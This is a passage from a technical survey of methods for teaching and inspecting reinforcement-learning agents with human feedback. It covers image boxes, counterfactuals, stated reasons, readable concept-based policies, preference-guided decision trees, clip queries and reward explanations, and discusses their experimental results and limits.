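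They also claim that EXPAND needs over 30% fewer human signals. In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, it reached a near-optimal policy with 35% fewer samples, and in Enduro it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 samples, compared with 120,000 for DQN-TAMER. The system requests feedback at fixed intervals, so an agent that finishes training sooner needs less of it. This saves signals, but each one takes more work to give because it includes boxes as well as a judgement.

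Programs supplied the feedback in all of these results. Trained agents judged the actions, and hand-written rules drew the boxes, for instance around the ball and both paddles in Pong. People taught the agent only in a separate test on Enduro, in which three graduate students taught for at most 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements when they also had to supply boxes, about 16% fewer than the 2,405 they gave without boxes, but the agent still learned faster with the boxes. Supplying boxes took little time partly because software had already outlined every lane and car, so the students mostly had to remove the outlines that didn't matter.

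### "It would have been good if"

A TAMER agent learns to predict its teacher's approval. From negative feedback, it learns to avoid an action but not what to do instead. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) lets the teacher add what would have made the feedback positive. If a cleaning robot tries to vacuum when it is already carrying dirt, the teacher can name a counterfactual action ("driving to the bin would have been good") or a counterfactual state ("vacuuming would have been good if you had been empty").

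Either kind gives the agent a second training example, this time with positive feedback. The loss adds the prediction errors on both examples to a third term,

max(0, cos(E, E′))

where E and E′ are the lists of numbers by which the network represents the two cases internally. The cosine is near 1 when the lists point in the same direction, so this term makes the network represent the bad case and its good alternative differently.

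Karalus and Lindner tested the method on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and crossing a grid, using a trained agent as the teacher each time. Counterfactual actions sped up early learning the most, while counterfactual states worked poorly in some tasks. All versions eventually reached the same level of performance. The researchers also tried adding correct examples unrelated to the current situation. These helped less, so the link between the mistake and its alternative was itself useful.

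The two kinds of counterfactual differed most when the researchers lowered the quality of the feedback to 75% by mixing in random answers. Counterfactual actions still beat plain TAMER, but counterfactual states now did worse than it. This matters because only the counterfactual state identifies the condition that made vacuuming wrong. A counterfactual action is a correction, in which the teacher tells the robot to go to the bin but not why. Counterfactual states are also harder to give, since the teacher has to describe a whole alternative situation. Karalus and Lindner suggest letting people drag objects around on the screen or describe the change in words, but leave open how people would use such an interface.

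### Reasons for preferring one behaviour

A preference comparison, like a score, doesn't include the teacher's reasons. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the teacher chooses the better of two clips and marks the time steps that decided the choice. The program computes how strongly each step influences its predicted reward by averaging gradients over 16 slightly altered copies of the clip. It then minimises the usual preference loss plus two others. One is high when marked steps have little influence or unmarked steps have a lot. The other penalises influence in general, because people usually point to only a few moments.

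Karalus has the teacher mark time steps because raw sensor readings mean little to most people. However, a mark shows when something mattered but not what it was. If the owner marks the moment when the cleaning robot reached the rug, the problem could still be the rug, the speed or the noise.

The test used three simulated walking robots and 700 comparisons from a simulated teacher. When the teacher made no mistakes, the average score was higher with reasons on all three robots, but the difference was conclusive only for the one-legged Hopper. When the teacher made various kinds of simulated human error, the reasons clearly improved the score in quite a few cases. But the marks came from a gradient-based technique applied to a trained policy, and a person watching the same clips might mark quite different moments.

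Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use sentences instead. A language model turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each clip into a vector φ. Their method, ReCouPLe, splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

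Both parts contribute to the clip's reward. In the strict version, training requires the first part to account for the teacher's choice and the second part to contribute equally to both clips' rewards.

Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on tasks in which a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour within each training task, so a model could learn to rely on colour instead of size. The researchers then swapped the colours. With two training tasks, a reward model without reasons picked the better clip in 60% of the swapped pairs when the task was to pick up the cube. Training the model to predict the reason as well gave 62%, and ReCouPLe gave 82%. ReCouPLe still scored 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. With four training tasks, however, it scored 86% on the cube-pulling task, compared with 91% for the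 model without reasons.

The network needed more than the teacher's sentence to link its "larger" direction to size. In one task, the larger cube was always red, so the network could have satisfied every loss by using that direction to represent redness. In another task, the larger cube was always blue, and the teacher explained the choice with the same sentence. Only size fitted both tasks. A teacher who gives reasons in a single room with a single set of objects may not provide that contrast.

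Hwang and colleagues generated their reasons automatically, and concede that real ones may be noisy or costly. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected theirs from human annotators, who compared 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot driving to a goal around obstacles. The annotators tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the reward model learned to predict both the choices and the tags. Nayak and colleagues also tried a penalty, unrelated to the reasons, on predicted rewards that are large or change abruptly. They then added the learned reward to the task's reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and three people judged the resulting behaviour without knowing which method had produced it.

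| What the reward model learned from | Reached the goal safely (weight 0.1; 0.2) | Preferred by the judges (weight 0.1; 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7%; 65.0% | 33.1%; 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3%; 68.3% | 65.4%; 66.6% |
| Preferences and the penalty | 75.0%; 81.7% | 68.3%; 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3%; 73.3% | 67.2%; 80.0% |

Reasons clearly did better than preferences alone. But the penalty did slightly better than reasons at the lower weight and much better at the higher one, and it required no explanations. Some of the benefit credited to reasons may therefore come from stabilizing a reward model that has too little data, which a study can't detect if it only compares results with and without reasons.

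### When the teacher leaves something out

EXPAND treats everything outside the boxes as irrelevant, so the agent learns to disregard any object the teacher forgets to box. In Pixel-Taxi, a teacher should box the taxi, the passenger and the destination. Suppose a teacher always forgets the destination. Once the passenger is on board, the destination is to the left in half of the attempts and to the right in the rest, and the agent has begun to tell the two cases apart. This example uses invented values and only two actions.

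| What the agent sees | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Destination on the left | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Destination on the right | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Destination blurred away | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the blur is strong enough to hide the destination, both situations produce the same image, and the network can give that image only one pair of values. With the destination on the left, the invariance loss is the average of |1.0 − 0.8| and |0.6 − 0.8|, which is 0.2, and it is also 0.2 with the destination on the right. The loss can reach zero in both situations only if going left has the same value wherever the destination is, and likewise for going right.

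The teacher's judgements are all correct, but they make matters worse. The blurred image gets the label "left is good" from one situation and "right is good" from the other. The advantage loss can satisfy both labels only if the two actions have equal value. If these effects dominate, every value in the table becomes 0.8, and the taxi picks a direction at random even though the destination is visible.

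An agent may still learn to use the destination even if the teacher forgets to box it. The teacher's judgements on the original images and the reward for a correct drop-off both encourage this, and the invariance loss, which trains the agent to ignore anything outside the boxes, has a weight of only 0.1. However, the agent receives that reward only when it drops off the right passenger in the right place, which seldom happens early in training. Each omission also affects many images, because the system copies the boxes to nearly two seconds of frames and makes five blurred versions of each frame. Guan and colleagues' simulated teacher boxed objects according to fixed rules, so their main results don't show how often a teacher can forget a box before EXPAND stops working well.

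Forgetting does less harm in Ross and colleagues' method, where the person marks what is irrelevant. If the person misses a grey patch, the program can still use it, just as it could without any marks. Marking something useful is more dangerous. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners of their coloured images as irrelevant, although the corners revealed the category, accuracy was lower than that of a network trained without reasons until the training set was large enough. Their method penalises the use of marked parts instead of deleting them because they expected people's marks to be imprecise.

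The strict version of ReCouPLe has the same weakness as EXPAND. If a teacher prefers a clip because the robot arm chose the larger cube and held it gently, but mentions only the size, training pushes the model to give no credit for gentleness. Hwang and colleagues' looser version requires only that the stated reason count for more than everything else. In tests on two tasks with several possible reasons and a misleading background colour, the looser version chose correctly in 79% and 90% of pairs, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version.

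What a teacher leaves out can also be informative. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) treats the features people mention as evidence of what matters to them, and creates extra training examples by swapping the features they don't mention. This is sensible if the teacher mentions everything relevant and the program can match their words to the right features, which the paper acknowledges is difficult.

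### Whether people can name what matters

All of these methods assume that someone who can judge a behaviour can also identify the features behind the judgement. Research on text classifiers casts doubt on this. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) cites Tan's warning that people who choose the right label may still give an invalid explanation, because explaining takes deeper knowledge than labelling. Explanations may also be incomplete. The guidelines for one dataset of sentence pairs, quoted in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021), encouraged annotators to state every element behind their answer but accepted just one for some pairs. This is reasonable for human readers, who can fill in the rest, but EXPAND would blur out whatever the annotator didn't mention.

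Human reasons have also had mixed results in this field. According to *What to Learn, and How* (2021), significant gains in accuracy from explanations "have proven elusive", and the quality of human reasons as a training signal varies between reasons and within a single reason. Teso and colleagues write that an explanation usually contains more information than a label, so errors in it can do more kinds of damage.

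Imperfect reasons can still be useful. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) derived noisy explanations from crude rules written by experts, such as checking whether a restaurant review contains the word "delicious". These explanations still improved on methods that ignored explanations. A rule like this picks out something relevant, and the expert doesn't need to annotate each review. By contrast, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) calls it laborious to mark the irrelevant regions of every example, and leaves the effect of incomplete marks to future work.

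Prompting people about a missing feature may not be enough either. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), naming the feature a robot was unsure about barely changed how well people's demonstrations conveyed it on average, and the results varied more from person to person.

The interface can make some omissions less likely. In Guan and colleagues' study, every detected car and lane was selected at the start, so the students had to remove an object before the system would treat it as irrelevant. This doesn't help if the software fails to detect an object or the teacher removes the wrong one. To notice a wrong removal before the taxi starts driving past its destination, the teacher would need to see which objects the policy uses. Ideally, the teacher could also edit the concepts it relies on.

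## Policies that people can inspect and correct

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. Everything these agents use to choose an action must first become a named concept, such as the distance between a paddle and a ball. A person can read which concepts decided an action, delete a concept, or attach a reward to it. An EXPAND agent's network, by contrast, contains no readable record of what it relies on.

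### From image to decision tree

A SCoBot playing a video game turns images into actions in three steps, and a fourth step makes the result readable.

1. An object extractor turns each image into a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's type, size, colour and orientation, and its current and previous positions.
2. A set of fixed functions calculates relations from this list, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
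3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning which action to take, given these numbers.
4. An existing algorithm called VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate the network, which acts as the expert and corrects the tree's choices. The tree then replaces the network.

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing a number with a threshold. In a skiing game, one tree steered right because the skier's horizontal distance from the left flag was above 15 pixels. Delfosse and colleagues train a network before building the tree because standard reinforcement learning works well on networks. The finished tree chooses the actions itself, so its tests are a faithful explanation of its choices, as long as the extractor has labelled the objects correctly.

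For the cleaning robot, the list would include the robot, the bin, the rugs and the patches of dirt. The robot's tree might contain the rule "if there is dirt here and the bin is more than two steps away, lay a rug". An owner who read this rule would know early on that the robot was covering dirt instead of removing it.

### Removing a concept or rewarding it

The first way to intervene is to prune a concept and train the agent without it. A person can remove an object, a property such as colour, a relation, a relation between two particular objects, or an action. Pruning works like a teacher's reason that applies to every state. It is stricter than EXPAND, which only discourages the agent from using anything outside the boxes.

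The other way is to add a reward based on the concepts:

extra reward = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …

Here gᵢ is the current value of a relation and αᵢ is a weight the person chooses. If the weight on the distance to the ball is −1, an agent 10 pixels from the ball loses 10 points. Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus can change which policy is best. That makes it useful when the task's reward is wrong, but risky if the person chooses the concept badly.

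### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, each player uses a paddle to try to hit a ball past the other. SCoBots trained without guidance won by an average of 17.2 points, while a human player won by 14.6 and random play lost by 20.7. But their decision trees showed that the SCoBots positioned their paddle by its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of play and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle the more reliable cue.

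To check this reading of the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary deep agents, which use a neural network to go straight from images to actions. Heatmaps of the deep agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which a sensible player would also watch, but they could not show that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle to decide where to move.

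Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. The new agents scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against the invisible opponent. The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so nobody could have found the shortcut, or confirmed that it was gone, from scores in the ordinary game.

The researchers also taught the agent to play without relying on the opponent by giving it an extra reward for a concept, keeping its paddle level with the ball. Early in training, the agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps with this reward, compared with every 2,200 without it.

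### When the reward is wrong

Pruning solved the Pong problem because the reward was right and the agent was using the wrong cue. In Kangaroo, the reward was the problem. The player, a mother kangaroo, is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Unguided SCoBots and deep agents scored points without completing the level.

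Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. Agents received it for moving left on some floors and right on others, with a smaller amount for moving up. The guided agents completed the level, and their average score rose from 2,777 to 4,050. However, the researchers had also removed every action that combines moving with punching, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement. They also had to know the layout of the level to write the reward.

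A reward based on a sensible concept can still produce the wrong behavior. In the skiing game, players must pass between pairs of flags, so the researchers first rewarded the agent according to its horizontal distances from the two flags. The agent learned to stop between them. After the researchers added a reward for speed, it went down the slope.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) makes the reward readable instead of the policy. Its algorithm learns a tree-shaped reward function from preference comparisons, and Bewley and Lecue used the tree to look for faults. In Kangaroo, such a tree could show directly that a punch was worth more than a step towards the joey. It would not have helped in Pong, where the reward was fine.

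### How well SCoBots perform

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, with 20 million frames per run and three runs for each type of agent. The guided agents had concepts pruned in every game and received extra rewards in some.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot without guidance | Guided SCoBot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
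| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Readable policies therefore don't have to perform worse than deep networks on these games, but the deep agents used for comparison were weak. In an older version of the games, which does not randomly repeat the player's last action, the same type of deep agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues report no SCoBot scores for that version.

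Guidance also made agents worse in Boxing and Tennis. In Boxing, the researchers had pruned previous positions, speed and velocity, which left the agent with no information about movement. This may have caused the drop, though they don't explain it. If so, people who knew the game well and had a full list of its concepts still removed something useful.

### What someone has to supply

SCoBots depend on an object extractor that someone else provides. These experiments used OCAtari, which reads the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. A household robot has no equivalent memory to read. To imitate a worse extractor, Delfosse and colleagues made OCAtari miss 5% of objects and added random errors, typically about three pixels, to the positions. Only the Kangaroo scores changed noticeably, but the agents in this test used neural networks instead of decision trees.

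People also have to choose the relations. Without them, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the neural networks did worse in only one. A tree that tests one number at a time can't work out a distance from two positions, as a network can. A list of objects also leaves out some features, such as the maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man.

Finally, the researchers acted as the expert users themselves. They knew the games, the concepts and the code, so the results show that designers can correct SCoBots. They don't show whether the owner of a cleaning robot could read its tree and prune the right branch.

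### Choosing between readable policies

A decision tree with hundreds of branches may be no easier to follow than a neural network, and people may disagree about how much performance to give up for a simpler tree. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the user decide this trade-off through preference comparisons while the algorithm is still producing trees. Earlier methods asked for feedback on readable policies only after training had finished.

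In the PASTEL method, the user must compare whole policies instead of short clips of behaviour, because the size of a decision tree is a property of the whole policy and can't be divided into rewards for single steps. PASTEL describes each tree by four features: the reward it earns, its depth (the longest chain of tests), its number of end points, and whether it uses a particular input or action. It assumes that the user's liking for a tree is a weighted sum of these features.

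1. The system trains an ordinary agent and uses VIPER to turn it into a varied set of trees.
2. It sets aside any tree that another tree matches or beats on every feature, since the user's choice between those two would reveal little.
3. It keeps several estimates of the user's weights, and shows the pair of trees whose comparison these estimates are least certain about.
4. The user picks one, and the system adjusts every estimate.
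5. For each estimate, an evolutionary algorithm breeds new trees. It takes trees that score well, swaps branches between them, and changes or removes some of their tests. The system then returns to step 2.

The adjustment in step 4 uses the Bradley-Terry model. If f and f′ are the features of the two trees, w the estimated weights, and o is 1 when the user picks the first tree and 0 otherwise, then

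change in w = α · (o − P(first preferred)) · (f − f′)

In an invented example with two features, both scaled from 0 to 1, tree A has a reward of 1.0 and a depth of 0.8, while tree B has a reward of 0.9 and a depth of 0.3. The system starts with a weight of 1 on reward and 0 on depth, so it gives A a 52% chance of being chosen. If the user picks B and α is 1, the weights become about 0.95 and −0.26. Depth now counts against a tree, and B scores 0.77 to A's 0.74.

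Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on balancing a pole and on a simple driving task with potholes. They simulated 35 users with different weights and ran each one three times, with 20 comparisons for the pole and 40 for the potholes. A score of 1 means the final tree suits the user about as well as any tree the researchers could find, and 0 means about as badly as possible. PASTEL beat two other methods on both tasks. One always chose the tree with the highest reward, so it was bound to do badly with users who cared about other things. The other kept the user's current favourite and compared it with random alternatives.

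| Version of PASTEL | Potholes | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All comparisons first, then new trees | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| No trees set aside | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random pairs | 0.971 | 0.988 |

The evidence for asking questions during training comes mostly from the pothole task. The initial trees there were poor, so a user who had to answer every question at the start was choosing only among bad options. On the pole task, the initial trees were varied enough that the timing of the questions did not matter. Choosing the pairs carefully made almost no difference on either task.

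PASTEL also did better than the random-challenger method at three levels of noise in the users' choices. However, according to the paper's formula, users choose most reliably at the level labelled "hard", so the results provide little evidence of how PASTEL performs with very inconsistent users.

A larger limitation is that the simulated users cared about exactly the four features that PASTEL measured, and combined them in the way it assumed. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a simulated user's weights for these features from a few dozen choices, but not that real people judge trees this way or understand the trees they end up with. Users also can't edit a tree directly, so someone who spots a bad branch can only hope that a later tree lacks it.

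### Preferences and explanations in a learning robot

In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people whether they understood a robot that was still learning. Each participant placed obstacles and a goal on a grid, then told the robot to travel clockwise or anticlockwise around the obstacles, or towards the north or south.

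The robot learned its route by Q-learning, and a program called a shield checked each action before the robot took it. If the action was unsafe, the shield replaced it with a random safe one. The shield then looked up the action the participant would prefer in that cell, and used it instead if it was safe and the robot estimated its value to be at least as high as that of the action already selected. The robot explained such changes with contrasts of the form "I chose this because if I had chosen that…".

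Under this rule, a preference can't force the robot to take an action with a lower estimated value. Once the robot reliably picks the action with the highest estimate, the preference matters only when actions tie. The preference has the most influence early on, when many estimates are still equal and the robot often tries actions at random.

Every participant saw four versions of the robot: one that followed their preference, one that gave explanations, one that did both and one that did neither. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood why it moved as it did, how well they knew what it would do next, and how closely its behavior matched their expectations. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined the three ratings into a transparency score.

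The robot that both followed preferences and explained itself scored higher than the robot that only followed preferences (p = 0.036), the one that only explained itself (p < 0.001) and the one that did neither (p = 0.002). The robot that only followed preferences scored higher than the one that only explained itself (p = 0.030), mainly because people better understood why it moved as it did. Compared with the robot that did neither, explanations alone made no significant difference, and following preferences alone did not significantly raise the score.

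Four versions allow six pairwise comparisons, so a strict correction would require p-values below about 0.008. If the published values are uncorrected, only the last two results meet that threshold. In that case, the study supports combining preferences with explanations, but it is weak evidence that preferences alone make a robot easier to understand than explanations alone.

The design may also have put explanations at a disadvantage. Participants had to state a preference even when the robot was going to ignore it, so the robot that only explained itself was giving reasons for disregarding their request. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that this made people feel ignored. They also found that people rated this robot as less sociable than the one that neither explained itself nor followed their preferences. People may simply find it easier to understand a robot that does what they told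 it to. Because the ratings measure how well people felt they understood the robot, they don't show whether anyone could predict its next move.

Following the clockwise and northward preferences helped the robot collect reward sooner, but following the other two led it away from good routes and slowed its learning.

### Requesting clips of an opaque policy

Many policies are large neural networks that nobody has converted into a decision tree. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people investigate such a policy by requesting video clips of particular behaviour. It needs a simulator in which the agent can act, but no access to the network's internal workings.

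The system first records the agent in the simulator and labels every frame with simple facts, which an expert has chosen in advance. For a car on a motorway, these include "in lane 1" and "behind another car". The user then fills in menus that describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. Someone might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind a car at some point, and ends in lane 4. The system translates this into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events:

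(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F(¬behind) ∧ FG(lane 4)

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not", F means "at some point", and G means "from then on". A search program reads through the recorded labels until it finds the end of a matching clip, then reads backwards to find its start. The search takes about a fifth of a second. The menus for the motorway allow 30,000 different requests.

Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could use the menus. They recruited 40 people online to match requests to clips or written descriptions, and analysed the answers of 38. With four options per question, about 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from misunderstanding the condition on the middle of the clip.

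A second study tested whether the clips help people find a fault. The researchers programmed a car to drive normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then switch to a policy of trying to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of this, guessed what triggered the switch, and then investigated. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that picks out important moments automatically.

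Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. On a scale from 0 to 3, the ASQ-IT group's average rose from 1.0 for first guesses to 1.9 for final answers, while the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Part of that fall comes from the scoring. A first guess earned 2 points if it included the exact trigger among several suggestions, but a final answer had to be a single suggestion, so it couldn't earn 2. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users scored 2 on their first guess, compared with one of the eight ASQ-IT users.

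With so few participants, how they worked is more informative than the averages. ASQ-IT users could test a guess by requesting clips in which the car was above another car but not in lane 2. Six of the eight revised their first guess, and four of those six improved their score. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a useful clip to appear, and three of them rejected the correct trigger and chose a vaguer one.

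The clips only show what happened while the system was recording. If a search finds no clips of a situation, the agent may avoid it or may never have encountered it. Clips also can't show which of two cues the agent is following if the cues always occur together. Ordinary recordings of Pong would show the agent's paddle moving with both the ball and the opponent, and no request for clips could reveal which one it was following, so Delfosse and colleagues had to change the game to find out.

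ASQ-IT also offers no way to correct the behaviour a user finds. A request searches the recordings but does not change the network, so the car will still try to crash the next time it is above another car in lane 2. The student who found this trigger knows when the car misbehaves but has no named concept to delete. A developer would have to create more training situations like this one, either penalise crashes or collect takeovers in them, and then record the retrained agent and repeat the search.

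## Agents that explain what they take the goal to be

Video clips and decision trees show a person how an agent acts. An agent that has inferred its reward function from a teacher can also show the teacher that function before a robot acts on it. The teacher's check is useful because demonstrations usually fit many reward functions, which can favor the same actions in every situation the teacher covered but different actions in a new one.

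### Why demonstrations leave the goal open

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop. It scores each path by

reward = w₁ · speed + w₂ · distance from the laptop

Path A goes straight over the laptop and scores 5 for speed and 0 for distance. Path B goes around it and scores 4 and 3. With weights of (1, 0), the paths total 5 and 4, so the robot takes A. With weights of (1, 1), they total 5 and 7, so it takes B. In general, it takes B whenever the weight on distance is more than a third of the weight on speed.

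During the lessons, however, the laptop stood at the far end of the table, and every path scored 2 for distance. The teacher chose a path with a speed of 5 over one with a speed of 3. These paths score 5 and 3 under weights of (1, 0), and 7 and 5 under weights of (1, 1). The gap is 2 either way, and the probability of the teacher's choice in the noisily rational model depends only on the gap. The robot would therefore learn nothing about the laptop from such demonstrations, however many it saw. Weights of (1, −1), which would make the robot seek out the laptop, fit them equally well.

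Features that always occur together cause the same problem. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from drivers who always stop for a person walking dogs. No dog appears alone in the data. The car could learn to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for every object, including a plastic bag. All four rules fit the data, but a car that learned to stop only for people with dogs might not stop for a stray dog.

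More training data from the same situations won't necessarily help an agent in new ones. Mahmud and colleagues gave two existing algorithms between 2 and 2,048 training examples and measured how well they ranked behaviour in new situations. Accuracy stopped improving after 128 examples when the reward was a weighted sum, and after 1,024 when a neural network computed it.

### Accepting or rejecting a reward function

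Their method, REVEALE, lets a person check an inferred reward function and correct it without new demonstrations.

1. The agent receives pairs of recorded behaviours, with the better one in each pair marked. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to work out how probable each possible reward function is.
2. A tester picks a situation from the recordings and asks the agent to explain its reward there.
3. The agent takes the most probable reward function and shows the reward it assigns, with a number for the influence of each feature.
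4. The tester accepts or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, the tester either writes out the correct numbers or compares the explanation with one from another plausible reward function and picks the better of the two.
5. The agent discards every reward function that conflicts with the tester's answers. It then repeats the tests until all its explanations pass.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), give a sample explanation for the car approaching a person with dogs. The explanation assigns 0.5 to the combination of a person and dogs, 0.25 to the person, 0.15 to the dogs and 0.1 to other objects. The low number for dogs suggests that the car may not stop for a dog without a person. The tester can notice this without having thought of stray dogs beforehand and without testing the car on a real dog.

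Each comparison rules out some directions for the weights. In the laptop example, the agent might show weights of (1, 0) and then (1, 1), and the tester picks the second. The agent then keeps only weights whose direction is closer to (1, 1) than to (1, 0), which means the weight on distance must be at least 0.41 times the weight on speed. The robot chooses path B if that ratio is above a third, so this one answer ensures that it will go around the laptop.

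Mahmud and colleagues show that, for weighted sums, each comparison between two random explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average. Seven comparisons would therefore remove 99% of them. They caution that real explanations may not be random in the way the proof requires. In their experiments, accuracy peaked only after 64 comparisons for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

They also show that a single explanation written by the tester can completely determine the weights. This has little practical use, because the correct explanation of a weighted sum is the list of weights, and a tester who could write that list wouldn't need the agent to infer anything.

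### How well REVEALE performed

Mahmud and colleagues built five small simulated worlds with misleading training data, whose patterns no longer held in the test versions. Lava Land had no lava in its training data. During training, Coin Rush always used the same colours for its coins and enemies, and Water World always had water in the same places. In a route-planning task, roads with good mobile reception tended to have bad accident records. The fifth world, Dog Walk, was the example with the stray dog.

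The agents used three kinds of explanation. A gradient shows how the reward would change if each feature increased slightly. A saliency map shows the size of that change but not its direction. LIME, an older technique for explaining classifiers, fits a simple weighted sum to the rewards of similar situations.

The table gives averages over 60 runs in which the tester compared pairs of explanations. Lower is better in the first three rows, which are losses, and higher is better in Coin Rush.

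| World | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | LIME | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Walk (loss) | 4.19 | 2.01 | 15.6 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Lava Land (loss) | 7.72 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Route planning (loss) | 6.20 | 4.41 | 4.51 | 5.07 | 3.58 |
| Coin Rush (reward) | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

In Water World, all three kinds of explanation led to the best possible result.

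The Dog Walk agent did almost four times worse with saliency maps than with no explanations. The maps showed that dogs mattered, but not whether the car should stop for them or drive at them. Even a tester who gives only correct answers can therefore make an agent worse if the explanations leave out something essential.

Mahmud and colleagues assumed that the tester's answers were always accurate, and they reported no human testers. Their results show that correct judgements of explanations contain information that the recorded behaviour lacks, but not whether people can make 64 or 256 such judgements correctly.

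Mahmud and colleagues' 2024 paper extends the idea to agents that explain their behaviour as well as their objectives. A critic, which may be a person or a program, gives feedback on both the behaviour and the explanation. For example, if a car stops for a woman with two dogs, a critic who saw only the behaviour would approve, but one who also saw the low number for dogs in the car's explanation would not. The paper presents only one case in detail, REVEALE, and leaves guarantees for critics who make mistakes to future work.

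### Asking about neglected features

REVEALE depends on a tester to notice what is wrong with an explanation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot look for the gap itself and ask about it. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), is unrelated to ASQ-IT.

They consider a teacher who concentrates on keeping the coffee cup upright. The cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time, which could mean that the teacher doesn't mind about the laptop or was too busy to control the distance. Merker and colleagues replace the single β of the noisily rational model with one for each feature, so the probability of a path is proportional to

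e^(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + …)

Here fᵢ is the path's score on feature i, wᵢ is how much the teacher cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. If either βᵢ or wᵢ is zero, the feature drops out. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the teacher neglected the feature or doesn't care about it, so the robot has to ask which is the case.

1. The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the cup passed the laptop at 10, 25 and 40 centimetres, the variance is 225.
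2. It compares this with simulated demonstrators, some of whom control the feature and some of whom ignore it. If a variance of 225 is nine times as likely from those who ignore it, and the robot began with even odds, the probability of neglect is 90%. The full method compares every possible set of neglected features.
3. The robot names the most probable set to the teacher: "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop."
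4. The teacher gives new demonstrations that focus on the named feature.
5. The robot learns from both sets of demonstrations but weights them differently. It treats the first set as reliable about everything except the laptop, and the second as reliable only about the laptop.

The weighting keeps a correction to one behavior from teaching the robot the wrong lesson about another. If the teacher lets the cup tilt while steering the robot away from the laptop, the robot shouldn't learn that tilting is fine.

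When the scene contains many objects, a language model first removes the features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. Otherwise the robot would ask the teacher needless questions about features such as distance from a fork, which people rarely control.

ASQ can miss features it should ask about, because it looks only for features that vary a lot. In the opening example, every demonstrated path was equally far from the laptop. The robot would assume the person had kept that distance on purpose and ask nothing, even though the demonstrations contained no information about the laptop.

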